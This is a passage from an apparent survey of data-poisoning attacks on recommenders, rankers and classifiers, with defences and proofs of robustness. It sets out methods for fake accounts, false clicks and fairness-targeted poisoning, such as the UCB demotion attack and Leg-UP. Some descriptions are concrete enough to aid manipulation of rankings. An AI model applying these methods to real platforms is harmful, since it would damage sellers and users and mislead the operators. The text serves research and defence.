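The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a purchase divided by the chance of no purchase. On clean data b is zero. After the attack, the new sellers have 500 purchases from 12,000 visits, so the model learns a rate of 4.17% for them and b becomes about −0.19. In general

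b = −ln(1 + F/N)

where F is the number of false visits and N is the number of genuine visits to new sellers that ended without a purchase, here 9,500.

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so even a small negative b places all fifty new sellers below otherwise identical established sellers. A new seller could match an established one only if its other features raised its odds of a sale by 21%. The five sellers that received the false visits rank no lower than the other 45, because no feature in the model distinguishes them.

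The formula also implies that groups with little traffic are easier to demote, because their N is small. However, the effect of a very small attack would be smaller than ordinary variation. With 10,000 visits, chance alone typically moves a group's purchase rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The 2,000 false visits lower it by 0.83 points, while 200 would lower it by only 0.1.

If the model has a separate term for each seller instead of the shared feature, the attack harms only the five sellers it targets. Each of them has 10 purchases from 600 visits, so its learned rate falls to 1.67%. The other 45 sellers stay at 5%.

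A model can also include both the shared feature and the seller terms. The strength of regularisation, the penalty on large parameters described earlier, then determines how much the false evidence changes each of them. A heavy penalty keeps the seller terms near zero, so most of the false evidence goes into the shared feature's weight. With a light penalty, the seller terms can reflect each seller's own record. The last row of the table uses a moderate penalty, equal to five times the sum of the squared seller terms, with no penalty on the shared feature.

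| Model | Established sellers | Five attacked sellers | 45 untouched new sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, clean data | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Shared feature only | 5% | 4.17% | 4.17% |
| Separate seller terms only | 5% | 1.67% | 5% |
| Both, moderate penalty | 5% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

With the moderate penalty, the attacked sellers suffer most, but the untouched ones still rank below their established equivalents.

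The feedback loop then slows the group's recovery, because demoted sellers get fewer of the genuine visits that would dilute the false ones. Suppose the demotion leaves new sellers with 6,000 of the next 20,000 genuine visits instead of 10,000. Visitors still buy 5% of the time, so the group makes 300 sales instead of 500. If the platform retrains the shared-feature model on all the records so far, the new sellers' rate recovers to 800 sales in 18,000 visits, or 4.44%. With equal exposure it would have reached 1,000 in 22,000, or 4.55%.

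Neither figure returns to 5% while the false visits remain in the data. A platform that trained only on the latest period would exclude those visits and estimate 5% again. A ranker that relied on total sales instead of the purchase rate would not correct itself so easily, because the new sellers would have 300 recent sales against 700 for the established ones, and the ranker would place them lower for that reason.

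This kind of spillover can occur in real rankers without a column labelled "new seller". Dong and colleagues use one product's record to set provisional sales figures for its new substitutes. In matrix factorisation, once false ratings have changed an item's vector, training adjusts the vectors of the genuine users who rated that item, which changes their predicted scores for all other items. In generative recommenders, items whose codes have tokens in common also share some of what the model learns about them. Experiments are needed to measure how far a false record spreads in such models.

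### Fairness attacks on classifiers

The model in the illustration is a classifier because it predicts which of two outcomes a case will have. Outside ranking, researchers have tested whether attackers can use false training records to make a classifier treat two groups of people differently.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, considered classifiers that predict a favourable or an unfavourable outcome for people in a privileged and an unprivileged group. Their attack aims to lower the ratio

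D = (share of unprivileged people with a favourable prediction) ÷ (share of privileged people with one)

A value of 1 means equal shares. A rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sets the minimum acceptable value at 0.8. The attacker faces the two-level optimisation problem described earlier, with a different measure of success. Because D changes in jumps as individual predictions flip, the simulated attack used a smooth measure instead. It took a clean sample, gave every unprivileged person the favourable label and every privileged person the unfavourable one, and searched for false records that would maximise the classifier's error on those labels. The more such errors a classifier makes, the more it favours the privileged group.

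Each false record begins as a genuine one with its label reversed. The attack then adjusts the record's features step by step in the direction that increases the error. In a two-dimensional example, this tilts the line between favourable and unfavourable predictions, so more unprivileged people receive unfavourable ones.

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The records cover 6,167 people and include whether police rearrested them within two years of release. The attack widened the disparity between groups in both datasets and affected fairness much more than an ordinary attack on accuracy did. It also worked when the attacker had only similar data and a surrogate model. Once false records exceeded about 20%, though, this version became erratic and lowered accuracy enough to be easy to notice. Decision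 trees and random forests, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, were less affected than models that draw a single boundary.

On the synthetic data, the disparity grew mainly because the classifier more often gave privileged people favourable predictions they did not deserve. It also wrongly refused unprivileged people less often than before. A growing gap between groups is therefore not enough to show that the worse-off group lost anything, and the same problem arises with recommenders.

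Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, proved that an attacker with enough false records can make a naive Bayes classifier judge people by their group alone. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the pieces together. Let S be a person's group and Y the outcome, with 1 standing for the advantaged group and for the favourable outcome. For someone in group s, the classifier compares the outcome that matches the group with the opposite one:

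[P(Y=s) / P(Y=1−s)] × [P(S=s | Y=s) / P(S=s | Y=1−s)] × [the same ratio for every other feature]

If the product exceeds 1, the classifier predicts the outcome that matches the group. The attacker adds records in which outcome and group always match, with enough of each kind to make the two outcomes equally common, so the first ratio becomes 1. The attacker draws the other features uniformly at random, which pulls their ratios towards 1, and only the second ratio keeps growing.

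For example, if there are 100 genuine records of each outcome, split evenly between the groups, the second ratio is 1. Adding 100 false records for each group raises it to 0.75/0.25, or 3, and adding 900 for each raises it to 19. A person's other features would then have to favour the opposite outcome by more than 19 to 1 to change the prediction.

The proof assumes an unlimited supply of false records. The practical version of the attack needs fewer, because it copies genuine records that a surrogate model does not yet classify by group and gives the copies the label that matches their group. Chan and Tong's main comparison adds as many false records as there are genuine ones, although they describe the poison as a "small fraction" of the data.

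They used that amount on three datasets (German credit, drug use and COMPAS), grouping people by gender and testing four types of classifier. They measured the gaps between the groups in the rates of correct and undeserved favourable predictions, and took the larger gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap grew by 0.16 to 0.83, while accuracy fell by 0.04 to 0.42. A classifier that lost 0.42 would be right at most 58% of the time, so an operator who tested it on clean data would probably notice.

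An older attack sometimes widened the gap nearly as much while reducing accuracy less. Against logistic regression on COMPAS, it raised the gap by 0.67 and reduced accuracy by 0.13, while the new attack raised the gap by 0.77 and reduced accuracy by 0.28. The new attack's clearest advantage was against decision trees, on which the older attacks had little effect.

These results support the mechanism in the seller illustration, where the attacker pairs a group with an outcome until the model relies on the pairing. But the illustration uses a very different amount of false data, with one false visit for every ten genuine ones, and its attacker aims to shift the order slightly, not to make a classifier ignore everything except the group.

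### Aiming at an audience

Some attacks on recommenders are aimed at a particular group of users. In a segment attack, fake accounts give high ratings to the target item and to similar items that the intended audience already likes. According to *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024), this places the fake accounts in the same cluster as genuine fans of such items, and the recommender then suggests the target item to those fans. The attacker needs to know which category each item belongs to, but not how the recommender works.

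In *Segment-based injection attacks against collaborative filtering recommender systems*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) studied simulated attacks on groups of users with similar tastes. They reported that the attacks were highly effective against both recommenders that compare users and those that compare items.

Later attacks learn which ratings to use. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) introduced one called Leg-UP, in which a neural network writes the fake profiles. To aim it at an audience, the attacker counts only the segment's users in the training objective:

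loss = −Σ log [exp(score of the target for user u) / Σ exp(score of each item for user u)]

The outer sum runs over genuine users who gave four or five stars to every item in a chosen set. The fraction is the target's share of a user's total score, and the loss falls as that share grows. On a dataset of car products, the targeted version always reached a higher hit ratio within the segment than the general version, and generally did better there than the hand-made segment attack.

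These attacks promote a target item to a particular group of users. They also harm other sellers, because the target takes another item's place in each list, but the experiments measure the target's gain, not which sellers lost. Bansal and Baliyan (2019), in *Evaluation of Collaborative Filtering Based Recommender Systems against Segment-Based Shilling Attacks*, observed that researchers had widely studied segment attacks for promotion but rarely for demotion.

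*Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to show the target item to one audience while hiding it from everyone else. For instance, an attacker might want to advertise a food supplement to older people without younger ones seeing it and raising the alarm. The attack applies to federated recommenders, in which each user's device trains on its own data and uploads only suggested changes to a shared model. Malicious accounts upload specially calculated changes, so this is model poisoning, as defined earlier.

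The attacker picks a few items that suggest a user belongs to the intended audience, such as medicines and walking sticks. The target group is everyone who has interacted with all of them. The attacker can't see genuine users' vectors, so they use the malicious accounts to simulate users inside and outside the group and push the two sets of vectors apart. They also add similar items to the original few to describe the group better. They then calculate changes that move the target item's vector towards those of the simulated users inside the group and away from those outside it. When the item already ranks as intended for one set of users, the attacker concentrates on the other.

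They tested this attack on two sets of film ratings and one of computer games. In the largest set, 0.1% of users were malicious, and in the others 0.2% were. The target item entered the top five for everyone in the target group who had not already interacted with it. Outside the group, it entered the top five for 4% to 6% of users, but the top ten for 12% to 58%.

The target groups behind those percentages were also small. The percentages for the smaller film dataset are consistent with a target group of about seven people and about 935 others. If that is right, the item reached the top five for seven people in the target group and 59 outside it. On the games data, the same calculation gives 61 intended and 232 unintended recipients, so Spattack reaches its targets but does little to keep the item from other users.

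### Widening the gap between men and women

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, asked whether fake accounts could make a recommender serve one group of users worse than another. They suggest that an opponent might do this to damage a platform's reputation or get its owner into legal trouble. The attack maximises

unfairness = | average quality for men − average quality for women |

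They calculated this gap with three measures of quality, all for lists of 50 recommendations. Precision is the share of the list that the user turns out to want. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of the wanted items that appear in the list. In NDCG, wanted items count for more when they are nearer the top of the list.

The attacker doesn't know the platform's model but can see all or part of its training data. Reinforcement learning, which improves a sequence of choices by trial and reward, builds the fake accounts one record at a time. The attack proceeds as follows:

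1. A neural network summarises the existing links between users and items, including the false ones added so far.
2. A second network keeps track of the order in which the attacker has chosen items.
3. The attack gives every item a probability and draws the next one for the current fake account, which can't use the same item twice.
4. When the account is full, another part of the system states whether its owner is a man or a woman.
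5. At intervals, the attacker retrains a surrogate recommender on the genuine and false data. The reward is the resulting gap in F1 between men and women, and choices that widened the gap become more likely.

The stated gender matters because some platforms use it to train their models to serve men and women equally well. The surrogate includes this requirement so that the attack learns to overcome it. The ordinary recommenders in the experiments don't use the gender field, so only the choice of items can have affected them.

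The first dataset was MovieLens-1M, which covers 4,331 men and 1,709 women. Wang and Ge added 180 fake accounts with 160 films each, equal to 3% of the number of genuine users. The second dataset was a month of listening on Last.fm by 587 people, including 319 men and 220 women. Wang and Ge added 60 fake accounts with 300 songs each, equal to 10% of the number of genuine users.

The attack targeted two recommenders, a neural network called NCF and a graph-based model called LightGCN. Each had an ordinary version and a fairness-trained version, whose training penalises differences in error between men and women. The table gives NDCG multiplied by 100, before and after the attack.

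| Dataset and recommender | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 5.25 → 5.61 | 5.16 → 5.43 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| MovieLens, NCF, fairness-trained | 4.42 → 4.68 | 4.47 → 4.76 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN, fairness-trained | 6.17 → 6.09 | 6.08 → 5.95 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| Last.fm, NCF | 24.64 → 23.67 | 24.44 → 21.46 | 0.20 → 2.21 |
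| Last.fm, LightGCN | 26.01 → 23.29 | 23.86 → 19.27 | 2.15 → 4.02 |
| Last.fm, NCF, fairness-trained | 26.08 → 26.69 | 26.13 → 25.44 | 0.05 → 1.25 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN, fairness-trained | 23.74 → 21.08 | 23.87 → 17.67 | 0.13 → 3.41 |

The gap grew in all eight cases. Wang and Ge report that unfairness in NDCG rose by an average of 297% for the ordinary recommenders and 1,260% for the fairness-trained ones. The second average comes almost entirely from two small starting values, so it is weak evidence that fairness training made matters far worse. On Last.fm, the fairness-trained recommenders' gaps began at 0.05 and 0.13, so modest final gaps amounted to rises of 2,400% and 2,523%. On MovieLens, the rises were 60% and 56%. For precision and F1, the average rises for the fairness-trained recommenders were 57% and 89%.

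A large percentage increase can also be too small for any user to notice. For NCF on MovieLens, the gap in precision between men and women rose by 150%, from 0.06 to 0.15 percentage points. In a list of 50 films, a man wanted an average of 0.87 films before the attack and 0.91 after it, while a woman wanted about 0.83 both times.

The absolute gap doesn't show which group is behind, or whether either group's score has fallen. With fairness-trained NCF on MovieLens, women had the higher NDCG before the attack and a slightly larger lead after it, and both groups' scores rose. With ordinary NCF on the same data, both groups' scores also rose, but men's rose more. The two rival attacks that Wang and Ge tested had a similar effect on NCF, so the fake accounts may have worked partly as extra training data.

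The measures can also differ on which group is worse off. In the case where women scored higher than men on NDCG, they scored lower on precision and F1, and those two gaps widened. An attacker who wanted to harm women would need a signed objective, which rewards lower scores for women rather than any difference between the groups.

The harm was clearest for fairness-trained LightGCN on Last.fm, where women's NDCG fell by 26% and men's by 11%. In a list of 50 songs, the average number that the listener wanted fell from 4.5 to 3.8 for women and from 5.0 to 4.7 for men. Women's NDCG fell in all four Last.fm cases, while men's either fell less or rose.

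That pattern is less likely to be noise than the tiny changes on MovieLens. But it comes from 220 women in one small music dataset, with fake accounts equal to a tenth of the user base, and the results have no margins of error. Adding more accounts did not always help the attacker. When Wang and Ge varied the number of fake accounts in their attack on ordinary NCF on Last.fm, the gap in F1 peaked at 20 accounts, about 3% of users. In the same setting, an attacker who could see only 30% of the training data still had a fairly strong effect.

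### Fans who promote a little-known song

Coordinated records can also help people whom a recommender neglects. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who agree to add one new song to playlists they already own. This is the playlist case mentioned earlier as borderline, since the accounts and playlists are real and each fan makes only one change.

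The simulation used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest songs to continue users' playlists. This version was trained on a million playlists from Spotify users in the United States. Before any intervention, 80% of its recommendations went to 10% of artists.

Success depends on where in the playlist the fans place the song. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, and it shows only the highest-scoring candidates. Close to half of the songs in the data occur only once. The model has hardly any evidence about what follows such a rare song, so placing the new song after it once may be enough to get the new song recommended. In the strategy that worked best for small groups, each fan therefore places the new song directly after the least common song in the playlist. Larger groups did better by placing it just before a popular song that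 many of their playlists contain.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification:

amplification = (rise in the share of test playlists that receive the song) ÷ (share of training playlists that the fans control)

A value of 1 means the song's presence in the recommendations matches its presence in the training data. Fans with about 250 playlists, 0.025% of the total, reached a value of up to 25. Songs that naturally occurred about as often received one-fortieth as many recommendations. The system recommended the new song for roughly 0.6% of test playlists.

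With 2% of playlists, the second strategy achieved an amplification of about 10, meaning the song was recommended for roughly one playlist in five. Placing the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect. Random placement worked only for larger groups. At 0.1% of playlists, random placement had an average amplification of 3.4 with a standard deviation of 4.5, so its success depended largely on luck.

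To use the small-group strategy, fans need to know which songs are rare in the training data. They could estimate this from the play counts Spotify displays. Using counts from 2024, a group with 1% of playlists got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 0.1% got about half.

Unlike most of the attack experiments, this one also examined which songs lost recommendations. When the fans controlled 1% of playlists, the new song displaced songs at every level of popularity. No other song's recommendations changed nearly as much as the target's, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign that the losses fell on a particular rival. The new song rarely displaced one that the listener would have wanted. When the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, this happened in fewer than 15% of the cases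 where the model recommended the new song.

The study shows that coordinated fans can get one unknown song recommended more often, but not that the method would help unknown artists in general. Recommendation lists have a fixed number of places, so if the fans of many small artists used the method at once, they would also displace each other's songs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use it to gain still more exposure, and that an individual who controls many playlists could use it too.

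### The missing test on sellers

Most of this research concerns the people who receive predictions or recommendations. Solans and colleagues compared groups of people classified by a model, as did Chan and Tong. Wang and Ge compared the quality of recommendations for men and women. In the segment attacks and Spattack, the attacker chooses an audience and promotes an item to it. The playlist study comes closest to studying suppliers because it tracked the exposure of other songs, but its fans promoted one song and didn't try to demote any group.

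False records about some sellers can lower the exposure of others in their group when a model uses features the sellers share, as the illustration shows. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that measures this effect, so its size in a realistic ranker is uncertain.

The results for users can't show how an attack affects groups of sellers. As in the earlier example of tents and kettles, an attack might ruin a class of sellers without changing any of Wang and Ge's measures, or widen the gap between men and women without changing any seller's total exposure.

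A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would add false visits to a few sellers in a group, retrain the ranker and measure the exposure of the group's untouched members. They would compare this with the same sellers' exposure under clean data and in a control run with the same number of false visits spread across sellers of all kinds. Repeating the test at several strengths of regularisation would show how much of the damage passes through shared features. The data would have to identify each item's seller, which the film and music datasets in these experiments do not.

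## Mathematical limits on attack and defence

A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a simulation measures only what one attack did to one model on one dataset. But the assumptions have to be simple enough to analyse mathematically, and the guarantee may be worthless on a platform where they don't hold.

### Counting the clicks that a wrong ranking loses

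*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a platform that must learn how to rank its products while customers use it. Customers arrive one at a time and look down the list from the top. A customer who likes a product clicks on it and stops. Otherwise she either leaves or looks at the next one. Up to F of the T visits come from fake users, who may click on anything or nothing, and the platform can't tell them from real customers.

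The usual measure of failure is regret:

regret = expected real clicks under the best ranking − expected real clicks under the rankings shown

Golrezaei and colleagues calculate regret, the number of clicks a platform loses by not always showing the best ranking, for the most damaging strategy the fake users could choose. If the best ranking draws a click from 30% of customers and a wrong one from 20%, a platform that always shows the wrong one loses an average of one click every ten visits, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of visits, T. A platform that finds the best ranking loses clicks only while it is learning. Without fake users, good algorithms have regret of order log T, so each tenfold increase in visits adds about the same number of lost clicks.

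### An early attack with a lasting effect

Many of these algorithms use an upper confidence bound, or UCB. They give each product a score, which in one common version is

score = observed click rate + √(2 log t / v)

where t is the number of visits so far and v is the number of times customers have seen the product. The second term is an allowance for uncertainty. It is large for products that few people have seen, so the platform gives them a chance.

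Golrezaei and colleagues proved that about log² T fake users can defeat this method. In their example there are two products, and real customers look only at the top one. Everyone who sees product one clicks on it, but only half of those who see product two do. The fake users arrive first and click on nothing for 2 log² T visits. For another 2 log² T visits, they click on product two whenever it is on top and never on product one, and then they leave.

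With a million visits, log² T is about 191, so the attack takes about 764 visits, or less than 0.08% of the total. In the first stage, the platform shows each product about 191 times and records no clicks. In the second, product two collects about 382 clicks, which brings its observed rate to two-thirds. As real customers visit, that rate falls towards its true value of one-half. Product one still has no clicks, and its allowance reaches only 0.38 by the millionth visit, so the platform never shows it on top again and loses about 500,000 clicks.

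The square in log² T limits product one's allowance. After log² T views, the allowance can't exceed √(2/log T), which shrinks as T grows. After only log T views, it could climb back to √2, enough to return the product to the top.

Fake clicks on product two alone would not have been enough, because the platform would have shown it to real customers, whose behaviour would have corrected the estimate. An underestimated product gets no such correction because nobody sees it. The lasting damage here comes from demotion, whereas the single-item experiments described earlier measured only promotion. However, the victim is a new product, and Golrezaei and colleagues expect the attack to do less harm if the fake users arrive later.

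### Making room for fake users in the estimate

A platform that can estimate F, perhaps from past data, can allow for it. The Fake-Aware Ranking algorithm (FAR) of Golrezaei and colleagues assumes that a product's true click rate lies in the range

observed click rate ± [√(log(2nT/δ) / v) + F/v]

where n is the number of products and δ is a small number that controls the risk of error. Since F fake users can shift an average of v observations by at most F/v, the last term covers anything they might have done. FAR ranks one product permanently above another only when their ranges no longer overlap. Until then it favours the product with fewer views, so real customers continue to see a product with a falsely poor record.

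For a fixed set of products with clear differences in appeal, FAR's regret is of order log T + F. In the two-product example, the constants in the proof limit the loss to about 6,900 clicks, compared with about 500,000 under UCB.

If the platform doesn't know F, it can use a second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC). For a million visits, FORC runs about 20 learning processes, called levels, side by side. It assigns each visit to one level at random. About half go to level one, a quarter to level two, an eighth to level three and so on. If there are 1,000 fake visits, level ten receives about one of them on average, so its conclusions are reliable, but it learns slowly.

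To make up for that, FORC shares information between levels. When it establishes at one level that one product is better than another, it copies the finding to every lower level. If this contradicts a lower level's own findings, FORC discards that level and all those below it. It also speeds up learning at higher levels by using the lower levels' observations at a reduced weight. The resulting regret is of order F log T.

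Golrezaei and colleagues tested FAR and FORC in 100 simulations with ten products and two million visits, of which about 20,000 were fake. Customers looked at four products, and the fake users tried to lift the sixth and seventh best into view. The UCB algorithm did better at first but settled on a ranking that included the two promoted products. Both FAR and FORC eventually found the right order, and FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR even though it wasn't given F.

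The simulation also shows how loose the guarantees are. FAR's worst-case bound contains a term of order n²F, which exceeds the two million visits in the simulation, so the bound guarantees nothing there. FAR still did well, but it was run with half the allowance for fake users that the proof requires. The proofs also assume that the products' appeal never changes. If fake users make up a fixed share of traffic, F grows as fast as T, and so do both bounds.

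Later research follows the same pattern. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) presents one algorithm that needs to know how much false feedback to expect and another that doesn't. The second has a slightly larger regret bound. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) uses a limit C on the total size of the changes to clicks instead of a count of fake users. The platform doesn't know C.

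### What it costs to steer a ranker

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, studied an attacker who sees each user's clicks and can change them before they reach the platform. They proved that, over T rounds, the attacker can make the platform choose the target item almost all the time by changing only on the order of log T clicks.

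In the simplest case the platform shows one of L items at a time. The attacker leaves the target's clicks alone and deletes some of its rivals' clicks, so that their observed rates stay below the target's by a chosen margin Δ₀. With high probability, a UCB algorithm then shows the target at least

T − (L − 1)(1 + 3 log T / Δ₀²)

times. With ten items and a margin of 0.1, the rivals appear in at most about 37,300 of the first million visits, and the attacker changes at most one click in each. For ten million visits the limit is about 43,500. Ten times the traffic therefore costs the attacker at most 17% more.

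Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, proved a similar result for an attacker who changes the list users see, for example through a malicious browser extension. The attacker first adds unappealing items to the catalogue. Whenever the platform ranks one of the target's rivals, the attacker shows the user one of these items instead, and the platform attributes the lack of clicks to the rival. The attack works against any algorithm that would otherwise show the best list in all but a vanishing share of visits, and the number of replacements grows more slowly than T.

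They also describe an attack on clicks that is closer to the two-product example. For a limited period at the start, the attacker records a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else, then stops. They prove that this attack defeats two well-known ranking algorithms, BatchRank and TopRank.

These results are consistent with the guarantees for FAR and FORC. FAR's guarantee covers attackers who affect up to F visits, and an attacker who can alter clicks for as long as rivals appear may exceed that number. FAR does force the attacker to affect more visits, because it keeps showing the rivals for longer before it settles on an order. The attackers in these proofs are also unusually powerful. Someone with a few hundred fake accounts can withhold their own clicks from a rival but can't delete a genuine customer's clicks.

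### Limits on each rater, and on many identities

A platform can also limit how much any one person's ratings count. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposes giving every rater a small amount of credit that caps how far they can move a prediction. For example, the system might predict that a user will give a kettle 4 stars, while a new rater's opinion would lower this to 2. If the rater's credit allows a tenth of that change, the prediction becomes 3.8. When the user later rates the kettle, the rater gains credit if the change made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made it less accurate. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a letter by the same researchers, compares this with prediction markets, which reward or punish participants for the changes they make to a shared forecast.

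Because credit can't fall below zero, the total harm a rater does can't exceed their starting credit plus the value of any help they gave. An attacker with n accounts has n times the starting credit, so a platform that expects more fake accounts has to give each newcomer less. Honest newcomers then take longer to gain influence. If credit can at most double with each useful rating, a rater who starts with a thousandth of full credit needs about ten useful ratings to reach it, and one who starts with a millionth needs about twenty.

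This loss is unavoidable. According to IGERT, a US research-training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender robust against n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n of information from each genuine rater. The limiter also can't judge a rater until users have given ratings of their own. Because the limiter restricts only net harm, an attacker could build up credit by rating popular films or kettles accurately, then use it to damage one rival.

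How easily a recommender can be manipulated also depends on its algorithm. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, a 2009 preprint by Van Roy and Yan, compares nearest-neighbour methods, which base predictions on the most similar users, with a class of algorithms they call linear. They found nearest-neighbour methods easy to manipulate. If a system uses the 20 most similar users, 20 fake accounts that copy a user's history could fill all those places, however many genuine users there are. A linear algorithm's estimate of how people rate things is roughly a weighted average of the estimates from the genuine and the false data. If 1% of the data is false, it gets 1% of the weight. Van Roy and Yan proved that linear algorithms, and those that become linear as data accumulates, are more robust.

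*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a reputation system can't withstand a person who creates unlimited identities if reputation depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom and the system treats all users alike. An attacker can create a fake copy of every user and every link in the network. The copy of the most trusted user then has the same pattern of links as the original, and therefore the same reputation.

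A system can avoid this by measuring trust outwards from a user it knows to be honest. If trust flows along links like water through pipes, none of the attacker's accounts can receive more trust than honest users have given to all of them combined, however many accounts the attacker creates. In a marketplace, however, a new seller whom nobody trusts yet looks much like a fake one.

### A certificate for recommendation lists

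Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, offer a guarantee for individual recommendation lists. It states that at least r items from a chosen set will stay in a user's list whatever e fake accounts do. The set might be the items that the user would see without an attack, or the ones the user is known to want. PORE works with any ordinary recommender, in the following steps:

1. Draw a random sample of s users and train a recommender on their records alone. Repeat this many times, by default 100,000.
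2. For each user, let every recommender whose sample includes that user vote for one item.
3. Recommend the ten items with the most votes.
4. Calculate a margin of error for each item's share of the votes, because the samples are only a tiny fraction of those possible.
5. Calculate how far e fake accounts could change these shares. Only recommenders whose samples contain a fake account can change their votes.
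6. Assume the worst case, in which the attacker takes as many votes as possible from the chosen items and gives as many as possible to others. The number of chosen items still certain to make the list is r.

The fifth step depends on the share of samples that contain no fake accounts, which is

C(n, s) / C(n + e, s)

where n is now the number of genuine users and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. For the 943 users of MovieLens-100K, the default sample is 200. With one fake account, 79% of samples contain only genuine users, and with ten the share is 9%. An item that leads every item outside the set by 27% of the user's votes is certain to stay in the list if there is one fake account.

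The formula implies that a small number of fake accounts is enough to void this guarantee. With the default samples and lists of ten, it can't guarantee even one item against 11 fake accounts on MovieLens-100K, equal to 1.2% of genuine users. On MovieLens-1M, where the default sample is 500, the guarantee disappears at 28 accounts, or 0.5%. The attack by Huang and colleagues described earlier used 47 accounts on the smaller dataset and 302 on the larger. Smaller samples would protect against more accounts but lower accuracy.

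Without an attack, the vote does little harm to recommendations and sometimes improves them. Jia and colleagues compared the precision of lists of ten films for two types of recommender:

| Dataset and recommender | Single recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100K, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

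This comparison used larger samples, of 300 and 1,000 users, which protect against fewer fake accounts than the default ones. The main drawback is computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of recommenders. On a dataset of ten million ratings, the researchers trained 1,000 recommenders instead of 100,000. The calculation also requires clean data, which a platform with existing fake accounts may not have.

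PORE doesn't bound the number of users who will see an item that an attacker promotes, a problem Jia and colleagues leave to future work. Their theorem could be more useful to the victim of a demotion attack, because it holds for any chosen set of items. A platform could apply it to a single product, or to the products of one group of sellers, and calculate how many are certain to stay in each user's list. Jia and colleagues tested it only on the items that users wanted.

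PORE allows each fake account to rate the entire catalogue, which would be easy to notice. A later certificate, *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), is more realistic because it limits the number of items each fake account can interact with. The method represents users and items as a network, makes many copies with random users and links deleted, and takes a vote among the predictions from those copies. Lai, Zhu and colleagues report that this guarantees more correct recommendations than an earlier method designed for recommenders.

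### Sellers who respond to the rules

The proofs so far treat the number of fake records as given, but on a real marketplace it depends on what sellers stand to gain. *To Brush or Not to Brush* (Jin, Yang and Hosanagar, 2023) models two merchants, one with a more popular product than the other, who can place fake orders for their own goods. In the model, higher sales improve a product's place in search results, and consumers consider only the products near the top because searching takes effort.

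In the model, stricter enforcement can harm consumers. Making fake orders more expensive may discourage the merchant with the more popular product but lead the merchant with the less popular one to place more fake orders, so consumers see the less popular product first. Easier searching doesn't always help consumers either. Giving sales more weight in the ranking may help consumers up to a point and harm them beyond it, or harm them at first and help them later as the weight increases.

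Jin and colleagues also predict that counting only recent sales won't always reduce brushing and may lead the merchant with the less popular product to do more of it. A platform that adopts the remedy mentioned earlier, learning only from recent data, would therefore also have to consider how sellers will react.

These are possibilities in a simplified market with two merchants. Measuring how often they occur would require data on real brushing markets. The model covers only merchants who buy their own goods, not those who place fake orders to get a rival penalised.

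### Why a good total can hide a ruined seller

Regret measures the total loss of clicks across all products, so it can stay small even when one seller loses all its clicks. Suppose customers look only at the top product, and 5.1% of them click on a southern seller's kettle when it is on top, compared with 5.0% for a northern seller's. If an attack keeps the northern kettle on top for a million visits, the platform loses 1,000 of 51,000 clicks, or 2%, while the southern seller loses all 51,000.

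Sellers whose products are about as good as their competitors' are easy victims. Golrezaei and colleagues point out that when products have similar click rates, an attacker needs fewer fake clicks to reverse their order, and the platform loses less from the reversal. A platform that monitors only total clicks would therefore have little reason to investigate.

FAR would treat the southern seller better than its regret bound requires. While the two kettles' ranges overlap, it favours whichever has had fewer views, so each sometimes gets the top position. That protection comes from the tie-breaking rule, and another algorithm with an equally good regret bound might lack it.

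Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage that each malicious user can do. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, so a good average can't hide a minority's losses. But the protocol governs dealings between users, so it would need a new proof to cover sellers who compete for a fixed number of places in a ranking.

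## Tests on live services and published platform algorithms

Simulations and proofs leave out much of a real platform, including its checks on accounts, its retraining schedule and the parts of its ranker that outsiders have never seen. A few researchers have put false records into live public services. Others have run a platform's published code on ratings they generated themselves.

### False histories for individual users

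In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) showed that a web page could add false entries to its visitors' histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon. When someone opened the page, hidden code made their browser send requests to those services, which recorded them as the visitor's own searches and views. This attack, called profile pollution, changes a service's profile of one person without changing the shared model.

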